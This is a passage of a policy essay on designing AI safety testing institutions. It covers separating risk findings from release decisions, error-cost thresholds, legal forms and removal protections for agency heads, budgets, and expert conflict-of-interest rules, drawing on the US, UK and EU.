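Heather Douglas, another philosopher, extended the argument from the final conclusion to the work that leads up to it. Her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, examines dioxin studies, in which scientists had to make judgments in performing and interpreting the research. A pathologist examining a slice of rat liver must decide whether a borderline growth counts as a tumor. Douglas concluded that nobody can claim risk assessment is free of values, and that the regulatory process has to change to allow for this. An AI tester makes a similar judgment when deciding whether a half-correct answer about a toxin counts as a success.

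This weakens the Red Book less than it may seem to, since the 1983 committee also denied that assessment could be completely free of policy. But it does rule out the defense that testers "just report the facts". A better defense uses the distinction between direct and indirect roles for values that Douglas discusses in *Values in Science*. A value plays an indirect role when it affects how much evidence a scientist demands, and a direct role when it serves as a reason to believe the conclusion. A tester who asks for more runs because a missed danger would be terrible is using values indirectly. An official who wants the word "inconclusive" because the model's maker is a donor is using them directly, and no view about how harmful errors would be can justify that.

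Sheila Jasanoff raised a different difficulty in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her book on American scientific advisers. She argued that people negotiate the line between science and policy, often while competing for authority over a decision. Elected politicians lose some of their say in a question about an AI model if officials label it "technical", and the public may never hear the answer if officials label it "national security". Anyone designing an AI safety institution therefore has to ask who gets to classify a question, and should require that person to do it openly.

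In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes advisers who act as issue advocates, arguing for one option, from those who act as honest brokers, setting out a range of options with their likely consequences and leaving the choice to others. He is especially critical of advocates who present their preferences as if science required them. An AI institution could act as an honest broker by estimating the danger under full release, limited release and delay, without recommending any of them. But the list of options can itself favor one side, which is a good reason to let officials and outsiders add to it before testing begins.

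### Working out the cutoff

Simple arithmetic shows how much a decision can depend on the losses from errors. Let *p* be the probability that releasing a model would cause a specified serious harm that a restriction would prevent. Let *F* be society's loss from a false alarm, meaning the restriction of a harmless model, and let *M* be the loss from a missed danger.

If officials release the model, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. If they restrict it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because they lose something only if the model was harmless. Restriction is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

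*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

An official who considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm should restrict a model when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. For an official who considers the two errors equally bad, the cutoff is 0.50. If testers estimate the probability at 0.30, the first official should restrict the model and the second should release it, even if both fully accept the testers' finding.

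Anyone who knows the estimate and the decision can also use the calculation to work out roughly how the official weighed a missed danger against a false alarm. At an estimated risk of 0.30, restriction makes sense only if a missed danger is at least two and a third times as bad as a false alarm. Readers can then check whether the same official applied the same weighting to another company. This check is impossible if the testers publish only "dangerous" or "not dangerous", because they have already chosen a cutoff and readers do not know it.

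This suggests that elected officials should publish how serious they think errors would be for each kind of danger, before they know which model evaluators will test, and that evaluators should report the probability of each danger and the uncertainty in that estimate. An official can still treat a friendly company more gently later, but only by departing from a published position.

Officials can use the uncertainty in a risk estimate to judge whether more testing could change their decision. Suppose testers put the probability of danger between 0.15 and 0.45. With a cutoff of 0.10 or 0.50, the whole range falls on one side, so another month of tests is unlikely to change the decision. But if a missed danger is three times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 0.25, which is inside the range, and the extra month may be worth the delay.

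The formula is much simpler than a real decision because it assumes that officials have only two options and that a restriction works, although people may be able to get a similar model elsewhere. It is also hard to use for the worst dangers. If a missed danger is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 0.001, and no current test can reliably distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in five thousand. Officials then have to decide without a reliable estimate of the probability, and they should say so.

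A published cutoff also lets dishonest evaluators adjust their estimates to get the decision they want. A tester who wants the model released and knows that restriction begins at 0.10 can report 0.08. The Red Book's remedies, written reasoning and independent review, would make this harder, and a second team could produce its own estimate without seeing the first. These safeguards are imperfect, but a manipulated probability with a written derivation is easier to challenge than a one-word verdict.

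Politicians may well refuse to say how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one pandemic. They could publish only the cutoff for acting, or describe in words the evidence that would make them act, and leave that number implied. They can also delegate the choice of cutoff, as the US government has done by giving the director of the National Security Agency the power to set a threshold, but an elected official should still be accountable for the result.

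The same distinction limits Reich's comparison with the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which he cited as an expert body that tries to stay independent while remaining tied to politics. The Federal Reserve measures the economy, but it also sets interest rates within goals set by Congress. An AI institution that measures danger and leaves the decision to others takes less power away from voters, so its independence is easier to justify.

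### How three existing bodies divide the work

The European Union gives the two tasks to separate organizations, an arrangement the Red Book committee advised against. A 2002 law, passed after the mad cow disease crisis, created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to give scientific opinions, while the European Commission and the member states manage the risk. They must take EFSA's opinions into account, but they may also consider other legitimate factors. In July 2023, EFSA reported no critical area of concern in its review of the weedkiller glyphosate, though it listed gaps in the data. National governments then failed to reach the required majority for or against, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years. People who objected could see that EFSA had assessed the evidence and that the Commission had decided to renew the approval despite the gaps.

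Genetically modified crops provide a better test, because many governments wanted an outcome that EFSA's opinions did not support. Since 2015, EU law has allowed member states to ban the cultivation of an approved crop on grounds such as land use or farm policy, without having to claim that the crop is unsafe. More than half of them used this power in its first year, for all or part of their territory. A government that can lawfully reject a product for political reasons has less need to pressure the scientists.

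The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role in the findings. Its scientists assess published research in long chapters and draft a summary for policymakers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, by consensus, while the scientists check that the wording stays consistent with the chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without line-by-line edits. The process is slow, but a government that has agreed to every sentence cannot easily dismiss the summary afterwards.

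There is good evidence that this approval changes what readers learn from the summary. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed figures showing emissions growth for countries grouped by income. Some governments feared that the grouping would be used against them in climate negotiations. The evidence that approval changes the underlying science is much weaker, since the deleted material remained in the longer report. In a 2016 study of revisions to IPCC summaries, Katharine Mach and colleagues found that government review and approval generally made the text longer, which does not suggest that delegates mostly removed material.

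This arrangement would be riskier for an AI institution. Anyone can compare an IPCC summary with the published chapters, but the full test results for an unreleased model may be secret. In that case, if officials deleted a sentence from the public summary, readers would have nowhere else to find it.

The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, gives governments a smaller role. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations comments on the drafts, but the writers control the text and make no specific policy recommendations. Governments therefore have no approval session where they could strike out a figure, though they also have less reason to feel bound by the conclusions. Pressure could still come through the secretariat,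 which UK AISI hosts. The report is also a poor substitute for a testing body, because its writers review existing evidence and do not examine unreleased models themselves.

The table sets these arrangements beside American voluntary testing and the division of labor proposed above.

| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold | Who measures | Who issues the finding | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
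| EU pesticide approval | EU lawmakers, through the approval criteria | Companies supply studies, which national authorities and EFSA assess | EFSA | The Commission and the member states |
| IPCC | Nobody within the IPCC; governments negotiate climate goals elsewhere | Researchers, whose published work the authors assess | The authors, with governments approving the summary | Does not apply; each government sets its own climate policy |
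| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Nobody within the project | Researchers, companies and public institutions, whose evidence the writers review | The chair and the writers | Does not apply; the report covers no individual release |
| US voluntary testing | The company for its own release; the director of the National Security Agency for a federal threshold | The company and the US center | The US center, when officials let it publish | The company, subject to export controls |
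| Proposed division | Elected officials, in public and before the test | The institution's evaluators | The institution, with a probability and its uncertainty | The company or the official whom the law makes responsible, with written reasons from any official who decides |

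## Choosing the legal form, the head's protection and the source of money

Separating findings from decisions helps only if the people who produce the findings keep their jobs and budget after an unwelcome result. That depends largely on the institution's legal form. A designer can choose an office inside a ministry, an agency with its own statute, a multi-member commission, a body that answers to the legislature, or an industry-funded regulator. A hostile government can damage any of these, but some take much longer to damage.

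### Offices inside a ministry

UK AISI, the US center and the EU AI Office all have the simplest legal form. No act of Parliament created UK AISI, so the technology secretary can rename, merge or close it by announcement. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make the institute an arm's-length body, but it is still a directorate of his former department. Its staff have some protection because they are civil servants, whom ministers do not normally hire or dismiss themselves.

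The US center is in a similar position. Transformer points out that no law sets out the center's responsibilities, which include managing the agreements with developers and, in theory, coordinating other agencies on AI risks. A commerce secretary could reassign that work and leave the center open with little to do.

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, and could reorganize it by another decision. But the EU's AI Act gives the enforcement powers to the Commission itself, which would keep its legal duties even if it broke up the office. Changing those duties would require the European Parliament and the national governments to act together. The EU treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, although that rule is hard to police.

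With this form, a government can open an office in months, and testers inside a ministry can talk to the officials who need their results. But a new minister can undo the arrangement as fast as the old one made it.

### Statutes, commissions and staggered terms

An agency with its own statute is harder to abolish, because the government cannot do it without the legislature. But the statute does not necessarily protect the agency's judgment. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it allowed the president to dismiss the bureau's single director only for cause, and it let the bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve instead of waiting for an annual budget. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissal in 2020. The separate funding then gave the bureau little protection, because the president controlled the person who requested the money. In February 2025 the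 bureau's acting head, whom Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

A commission spreads control over several members, whose terms usually end at different times. If it has *n* seats and evenly staggered terms of *T* years, one seat opens every *T*/*n* years. A new president needs (*n* + 1)/2 openings to appoint a majority.

On a board with five seats and staggered five-year terms, one seat opens each year, so a president fills a majority by the third year. The Federal Reserve Board has seven members with 14-year terms, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026), so a seat opens every two years. A president fills two of those seats in a four-year term and reaches a majority of four in the eighth year.

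These figures assume that members serve full terms. If members of the seven-seat board left after seven years on average, a seat would open every year and a president could fill four seats in one term. AI experts with good offers from companies might well leave early, so a 14-year term could give a testing body less protection than it seems to.

Many American commissions also limit how many members may come from one party, often to three out of five. This stops a president from filling every seat with allies, but it can also help the president's party gain a majority sooner. If the other party holds three seats when the president takes office, only one of those three has to open for the majority to change. Depending on whose term ends first, that could happen in the first year or as late as the third.

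None of this arithmetic holds if the president can dismiss members at will, because a new president could then empty all five or seven seats on the first day in office.

### Humphrey's Executor and its end

For most of a century, American law allowed Congress to prevent such dismissals. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving any of the reasons the law required. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Supreme Court had held in 1926 that presidents may dismiss executive officers at will, but in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) it ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC mainly helped Congress and the courts, so it did not use the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of commissions whose members a president could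 remove only for cause, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

Trump challenged this arrangement soon after he returned to office. Executive Order 14215 of 18 February 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) declares a policy of presidential "supervision and control of the entire executive branch". It requires even independent agencies to send significant draft rules to the White House for review. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Issues Executive Order Asserting Greater Control Over Independent Agencies* (2025) explains that they must also align their spending, priorities and legal interpretations with the White House. A report on an AI model is not a regulation, so this review would probably not cover it, but White House control over priorities and spending could still prevent the test. However, the order cannot by itself override a statute, and a later president can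 revoke it.

The next month Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. He reasoned that the Constitution gives this power to the president, so the president must be able to remove the people who use it.

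The justices removed the FTC members' protection and left the commission's powers in place. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked whether Congress would have granted so much power if it had known that presidents would come to control it. Anyone drafting a law that gives an AI institution strong powers and a protected head should expect that if a court strikes down the protection, the president will control those powers. The drafters can reduce that risk by stating in the law which powers lapse if that happens.

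### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court protected one institution, the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs to 2038, over mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before her appointment. In *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted five to four to let her stay in office while she contests the dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the president owed her notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The justices did not fully define "cause", but said it must meet a "substantial threshold".

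The majority based the exception on history, seeing the Federal Reserve as a descendant of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Congress chartered those banks in the republic's early decades and gave presidents only limited control over them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, found "serious tension" between this reasoning and the Slaughter ruling.

An AI testing body would struggle to claim a similar historical predecessor. A lawyer might cite Congress's constitutional power to fix the standard of weights and measures, but in the nineteenth century the federal officials who did that work belonged to the Treasury, an executive department. The Federal Reserve is a poor guide to what American courts would allow for other institutions, though it may be a useful model for how experts explain themselves to politicians.

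### The case for presidential control

Defenders of the Slaughter ruling make a democratic argument as well as a constitutional one. Voters can vote out a president but not a commissioner. If the president cannot remove a commissioner who makes a bad decision, the president can blame the commissioner, and voters have nobody to punish. In 1789, James Madison described a "chain of dependence" in which the lowest officials depend on the president and the president depends on the community. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* argues that accountability requires the power to remove officials. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, stresses that the power belongs to "any president", so a Democrat will inherit it too.

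They also doubt that independent agencies were ever free of politics. Roberts cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice and one of the dissenters, who observed that insulating an agency from the president tends to give Congress more influence over it. Gorsuch used Humphrey himself as an example. Humphrey was a former Republican congressman with close ties to the lumber industry, which had suffered from an FTC investigation, and Gorsuch thought party loyalty had done more than expertise to get him the job. Protection from removal also covers appointees chosen for party loyalty.

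Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the Constitution never mentions removal and that Congress had limited it for generations. She called the result "a power unknown even to the English Crown", according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026).

The democratic argument is persuasive for officials who decide whether a model can be released, but weaker for people who only measure its dangers. A president who can dismiss a tester for an unwelcome result can also keep voters from getting information they need to judge the president. Defenders can reply that choosing which dangers to examine is also policy, but an elected official can make that choice without the power to punish anyone for the results.

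### What Congress can still protect

The Slaughter ruling leaves some room to protect the head of a body that only measures. Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power and cited an earlier case that set apart work "of an investigative and informative nature" in aid of Congress. He said Congress may establish independent agencies to assist with its own functions, but may not impose them on the president. The head of a body that tests models and reports the results to Congress therefore has a better claim to protection from removal than the head of one that licenses models. No court has decided such a case, and the body would probably have to leave the Commerce Department for the claim to have much chance of success.

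Inside the executive branch, the head's protection from dismissal may depend on rank. The Constitution distinguishes principal officers, who answer directly to the president, from inferior officers, who answer to an official below the president. Before 2026 the Supreme Court had accepted some limits on dismissing inferior officers with narrow duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the validity of these limits among the questions the ruling leaves open, along with that of job protections for ordinary civil servants. A law could have the commerce secretary appoint the center's director for a fixed term and allow dismissal only for stated reasons, but the courts might not uphold it.

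Congress can also require Senate approval of nominees, a minimum number of members for any decision (a quorum), or a supermajority vote. A supermajority requirement could force the president's party to win over a member from the other side. These rules can backfire in a testing body. If the body needs a quorum to publish a finding, a president could block publication by dismissing three of its five members and naming no replacements. It would be safer to let staff publish by default and require a supermajority to withhold a report.

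Procedural rules are probably the safest protection, because the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies do their work. Congress could order the center to keep every draft, record every instruction from higher officials and report on a fixed date. A president could still replace the director, but the new director would have the same legal duties.

Such rules need a remedy for when they are broken. A law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who looks for waste and misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving that notice. In September a federal judge found that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the officials. A duty to publish would be stronger if the law specified who could sue to enforce it,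 such as a congressional committee or a member of the public.

### Bodies that answer to the legislature

The United States already has expert bodies outside the president's control. One is the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. An AI institution on this model could survive a hostile president, although the president could tell federal agencies not to share secret information with it. It would also need companies' consent to test unreleased models, unless Congress gave it the power to demand access.

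An institution that depends on annual funding votes could not easily survive a hostile Congress. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise its members on science. Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 election, and Congress ended the office's funding the following year. The office had a bipartisan board and a good reputation among scientists, but it needed Congress to approve its funding every year.

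Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) shows how a legislature can share control of an expert body with ministers. The government created it in 2010 because many people suspected chancellors, Britain's finance ministers, of adjusting forecasts to suit their budgets. A 2011 act gives it "complete discretion" in how it works. The act requires it to judge the government's policies and forbids it to assess alternatives, which keeps the forecasters from campaigning for a different budget.

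The chancellor nominates the head of the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, but can't appoint or dismiss them without the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, whose members come from several parties. A prime minister with a loyal majority could repeal the act that requires this consent, but would have to do so in public.

In September 2022 Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng bypassed the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) by announcing large tax cuts without requesting a forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. Markets reacted badly, and he lost his job within weeks. In 2024 Parliament gave the OBR the power to publish its own assessment when a government announces very large measures without requesting one. An AI institution would need a similar right to start tests on its own initiative, because a protected head can do little if a minister decides what it may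 examine.

The head of the OBR was protected from ministers but still answered for mistakes. Richard Hughes resigned from the post in December 2025 after the OBR accidentally published its budget forecast online before the chancellor's speech.

### An industry-funded regulator

In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed taking oversight of frontier AI largely out of government. He called for an independent, industry-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), NDTV reported. FINRA is a private, nonprofit organization that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms fund it through fees, and firms that deal with the public generally have to join. It writes rules for its members, examines them and can fine them.

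This model would give an AI institution money and salaries that do not depend on Congress. A president could not dismiss its head directly or close it by cutting a budget. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can change them. After the Slaughter ruling, presidents can probably remove SEC commissioners at will, so a president could put pressure on the regulator by replacing the commissioners who supervise it. In 2024 a federal appeals court also found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, which suggests that judges will want a government body above any private regulator with real power.

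Industry capture is the more serious problem. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can offend one without losing much income. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models. If five of them funded an AI safety institution equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget, and they would probably also employ most of the people with the right expertise.

A compulsory levy would reduce this danger but not remove it, and would work best if the money went to a public body and the law fixed the formula. Drug companies, for example, pay fees that cover much of the US Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines. They cannot withhold payment from a reviewer they dislike, but they can bargain over how the agency works every five years, when it negotiates the terms with the industry before Congress renews the arrangement.

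The table compares the five forms. The times are rough estimates for a government that is willing to accept criticism.

| Legal form | Existing example | What a hostile government can do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office inside a ministry | UK AISI, the US center, the EU AI Office | Replace the head, change the mandate or close the office | Days or weeks |
| Agency with its own statute | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Replace the head and stop asking for money; closing it takes a new law | Days for the head, months or years for closure |
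| Multi-member commission | Federal Trade Commission | In the United States, dismiss the members or leave seats empty; where protection holds, wait for terms to end | Days, or up to three years with five-year terms |
| Body answering to the legislature | Government Accountability Office | Withhold information; with a legislative majority, end the funding | Days for information, the next budget for funding |
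| Industry-funded regulator | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority | Press the agency that supervises it to change its rules | Months |

### The two American bills

Congress has considered establishing the US center in statute. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June with colleagues from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032.

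That vote is the latest action listed in AIP's bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it before then.

A similar bill reached the same committee in 2024. According to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, its stated purpose included evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The 2026 bill's purpose refers only to evaluating AI systems. The shorter wording is probably easier for Republicans to support, but it also gives the center less ground to object if a minister tells it to stop testing for danger.

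A statute would make the center harder to close, and Transformer argues that it would help insulate the center from political influence. But a law that only established the center would not have prevented Burns's removal or the halt in publication. Preventing either would have required a specific clause. The bill also asks for a study of whether the center should move from NIST to another Commerce office or become a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State Department instead, partly because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with issuing a warning about an American product.

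Obernolte's larger proposal is the Great American AI Act, which he drafted with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Transformer reports that the bill would give the center $100 million, and Cybersecurity Dive reports $300 million over three years, which is the same annual rate. The bill would also let the center pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. Critics attacked a separate provision that would override state AI laws. Nobody had formally introduced the bill when Transformer described it in July 2026.

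The draft would also have the center license the private organizations that audit AI companies. Licensing would give the center more influence, but it is close to the kind of power over private parties that the Supreme Court calls executive. Congress may therefore have to choose between a stronger center and one whose head it can protect, unless it gives the licensing to a different office.

### Comparing the budgets

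Published comparisons put UK AISI's budget at six to ten times the US center's. The estimates vary mostly because people count the American money differently. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Transformer's total of about $15 million adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal government technology, because the center receives the loan over two years.

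UK AISI has given its annual budget as £66 million, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is 5.9 times an American budget of $15 million, which matches Transformer's "almost six times". It is 8.8 times an American budget of $10 million, which falls between the "eighth" in some accounts and the "roughly one-tenth" in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. That memo also mentions £100 million for the British institute, but this was its initial funding, so comparing it with one year of American spending would exaggerate the gap.

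The $20 million in Obernolte's bill would still be less than a quarter of the British budget. The bill only authorizes the spending and provides no money, so Congress would have to vote the actual sum each year. House rules prevented the committee from authorizing more than $20 million. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the center should perhaps have even more than his colleagues' amendments proposed.

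How the center is funded may matter as much as how much it receives. A loan gives the officials who manage the fund some influence over the center, and it ends after two years. In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists recommends a separate multiyear budget line, with a review by the Government Accountability Office in the third year. A government could then cut the center's funding only by changing a published figure. The Federation also suggests that a foundation attached to NIST could cover a shortfall, but this would be risky if AI companies or their owners were among the foundation's donors.

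### Legal independence and independence in practice

Central banks provide the best evidence on whether legal protection works, because researchers can compare their laws across many countries. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the laws of 72 countries on matters such as the governor's term and the grounds for dismissal. In industrial countries, banks with more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, the law made no clear difference.

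Cukierman and his colleagues therefore also counted how often each bank's governor changed. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom governors offered to resign when the government changed, and the bank went through nearly one a year. Developing countries that changed governors more often tended to have higher inflation. The researchers suggested treating more than about one change every four or five years as a warning sign, because the typical governor then leaves before the government does.

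Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence, because a governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades. Axel Dreher, Jakob de Haan and Jan-Egbert Sturm later found that governments dismiss governors when inflation is high, so inflation can be a cause of turnover as well as a result.

Studies of other regulators differ on how much legal protection matters. Martino Maggetti (2007) compared 16 European agencies and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop (2013) used a larger sample and found that agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice. Both findings can be true if legal protection usually helps but does not determine whether a particular agency is independent. A designer should therefore include the legal protections and then check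 whether officials respect them.

Three heads of the US center, Elizabeth Kelly, Burns and Fall, left in the three years from its announcement in November 2023 to November 2026. On Cukierman's measure, that is one departure a year, at least four times the warning level. If Burns never formally took office, as the Commerce Department's account suggests, the rate falls to 0.67 a year. Counting temporary heads would raise it.

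Three departures in three years are too few to prove much. If heads left at random at a steady rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate would run from about 0.2 to 2.9 departures a year. The low end is at the edge of what Cukierman and his colleagues considered normal. The departures were also not independent, since Fall got the job only because Burns lost it. The reported reasons for them differed too.

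UK AISI has also had an interim director. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, took the post in September 2025. A temporary head is therefore not in itself a sign of capture. A published record of when each head left, who made the decision and which findings were pending at the time would be more informative than the turnover rate, and would be useful from the first departure.

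## Selecting experts and handling their conflicts of interest

An institution with a well-protected head still depends on the people who run its tests, and most of them have outside ties. Most people who can test frontier models learned how at a company that builds them, or at a research group that relies on those companies' contracts or on donors with strong views about AI. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, notes that the best people in the field often have links to industry through research grants, policy work or red-teaming contracts, which pay outsiders to try to make a model misbehave.

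A rule that excluded everyone with ties to AI companies could leave an institution with nobody who understands the newest models. Without any rule, testers could judge a former employer's product while still holding shares in the company. Uneven enforcement helps a party in power most, because officials can cite a conflict against experts they dislike and overlook the same conflict in their friends.

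A conflict-of-interest rule can also be uneven by design. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, Trump's head of the Environmental Protection Agency, barred scientists with EPA research grants from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He argued that people who take the agency's money cannot advise it independently. The concern was not absurd, but he did not also bar scientists funded by the industries the agency regulates. Two federal courts ruled against the policy in 2020, and the agency dropped it. The reported removal of Collin Burns over his time at Anthropic raises a similar suspicion, since the government cited no rule that barred him.

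### From nomination to dissent

It is safest to set the qualifications for a post before anyone knows who will apply. The institution can then invite open nominations, have a panel of scientists draw up a shortlist, and let the responsible official choose from it and explain the choice in writing. The official still has a real choice but cannot easily appoint an unqualified loyalist.

Candidates should disclose their interests before they receive an offer. The form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) is a good starting point. It covers jobs, consultancies, research funding and expert testimony from the past five years, current shareholdings above €10,000, and the interests of close relatives. It also covers support from nonprofit organizations, so candidates would have to disclose grants from advocacy foundations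 as well as from companies.

An AI institution should also ask experts about any exit agreements they have signed. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. A tester bound by such an agreement would risk losing shares by writing a harsh finding about the company.

Once the institution knows about an expert's tie, it can keep the expert away from particular cases (recusal) instead of rejecting them. Suppose an institution has 20 testers, of whom five came from company A, four from company B and three from company C. A ban on former company staff would leave eight. If testers are recused only from cases involving their former employer, 15 can examine A's models, 16 B's and 17 C's.

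Recusal works best with a cooling-off period, a set time before someone may work on a former employer's products or take a job with a company they have examined. US ethics rules generally bar new federal employees from working on matters involving a former employer for one year, unless their agency makes an exception. A cooling-off period after government service is harder to set, because good candidates may not apply if it is long and unpaid.

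Fixed terms protect outside experts from being dismissed after giving an unwelcome opinion, but a renewable term gives them a reason to please whoever decides on renewal. A single longer term avoids this, but the institution loses good people who would have stayed.

Balance of viewpoints is the hardest of these safeguards to define. Reserving seats for Republicans and Democrats would encourage experts to see themselves as party representatives. It makes more sense to include people who disagree about questions that affect the work, such as how much a laboratory test reveals about real attacks, or how dangerous it is to let anyone download a model. They should all meet the published qualifications first, or an official could use "balance" to justify appointing someone who knows nothing about testing.

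An institution can give any tester the right to attach a signed dissent to a finding and receive a written reply, so that outsiders can see where testers disagree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for staff to file a "differing professional opinion". The right to dissent also makes political pressure riskier, because an official who persuades the majority to soften a finding cannot count on the minority to stay silent.

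### The EU's scientific panel

The EU AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the EU AI Office and warn it about dangerous models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works. The European Commission chooses up to 60 experts after an open call, for renewable two-year terms. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

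The regulation reserves at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and aims for between one and three experts from each country. Zenner, who works for a conservative member of the European Parliament, wrote that national governments had pressed the European Commission for these quotas. He doubted that every small country had a suitable expert and wanted the Commission to choose experts only for their knowledge of advanced models. Of the 60 members on the Commission's list, 49 come from those countries, one more than the minimum. Quotas make it harder for one government to fill the panel with its own people, but they do not guarantee that members know the subject.

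Campaigners had asked for a stricter rule on company ties. The Irish civil liberties group ICCL argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that AI companies had spent years buying influence in universities and that the Commission could not "actively manage" the resulting conflicts. It wanted the Commission to choose only experts who had none. It also warned that companies could challenge decisions in court if the panel did not look impartial, as had recently happened in a case about a medicine. Zenner, by contrast, thought industry ties were acceptable as long as enough members had none and the panel was impartial as a group.

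The disagreement depends largely on how many capable experts have no ties. ICCL expected the Commission to find them easily among publicly funded academics. That may be true for law or statistics, but is less likely for hands-on work with unreleased models, because few universities can get access to them. Zenner's standard has a different weakness, because small teams do much of the panel's work. The Commission may appoint a lead expert, called a rapporteur, and two contributors for a task. If 12 of the 60 members had ties to a company and the Commission picked three at random, there would be a 49 percent chance that at least one had such a tie. The Commission therefore has to check each team as well as the whole panel.

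A declared interest does not automatically disqualify an expert, and the Commission can instead exclude that person from particular meetings, drafting work or votes. Past employment does not disqualify anyone either. At least two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI.

The rules do less to protect members from the Commission. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, which identifies conflicts of interest, and the Commission decides who gets another term. The call for applications says the Commission may dismiss members who can no longer contribute "effectively" to the panel's deliberations, a vague ground that a hostile official could interpret broadly. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the AI Office made Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, its lead scientific adviser. He was still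 on the panel's published list in November 2026. Someone in both roles might have to help decide whether to warn the office he advises.

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel may send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at the level of the whole EU or meets the legal conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or take other measures. It can also close the alert without acting. The two weeks start only when the AI Office has all the information it asks for.

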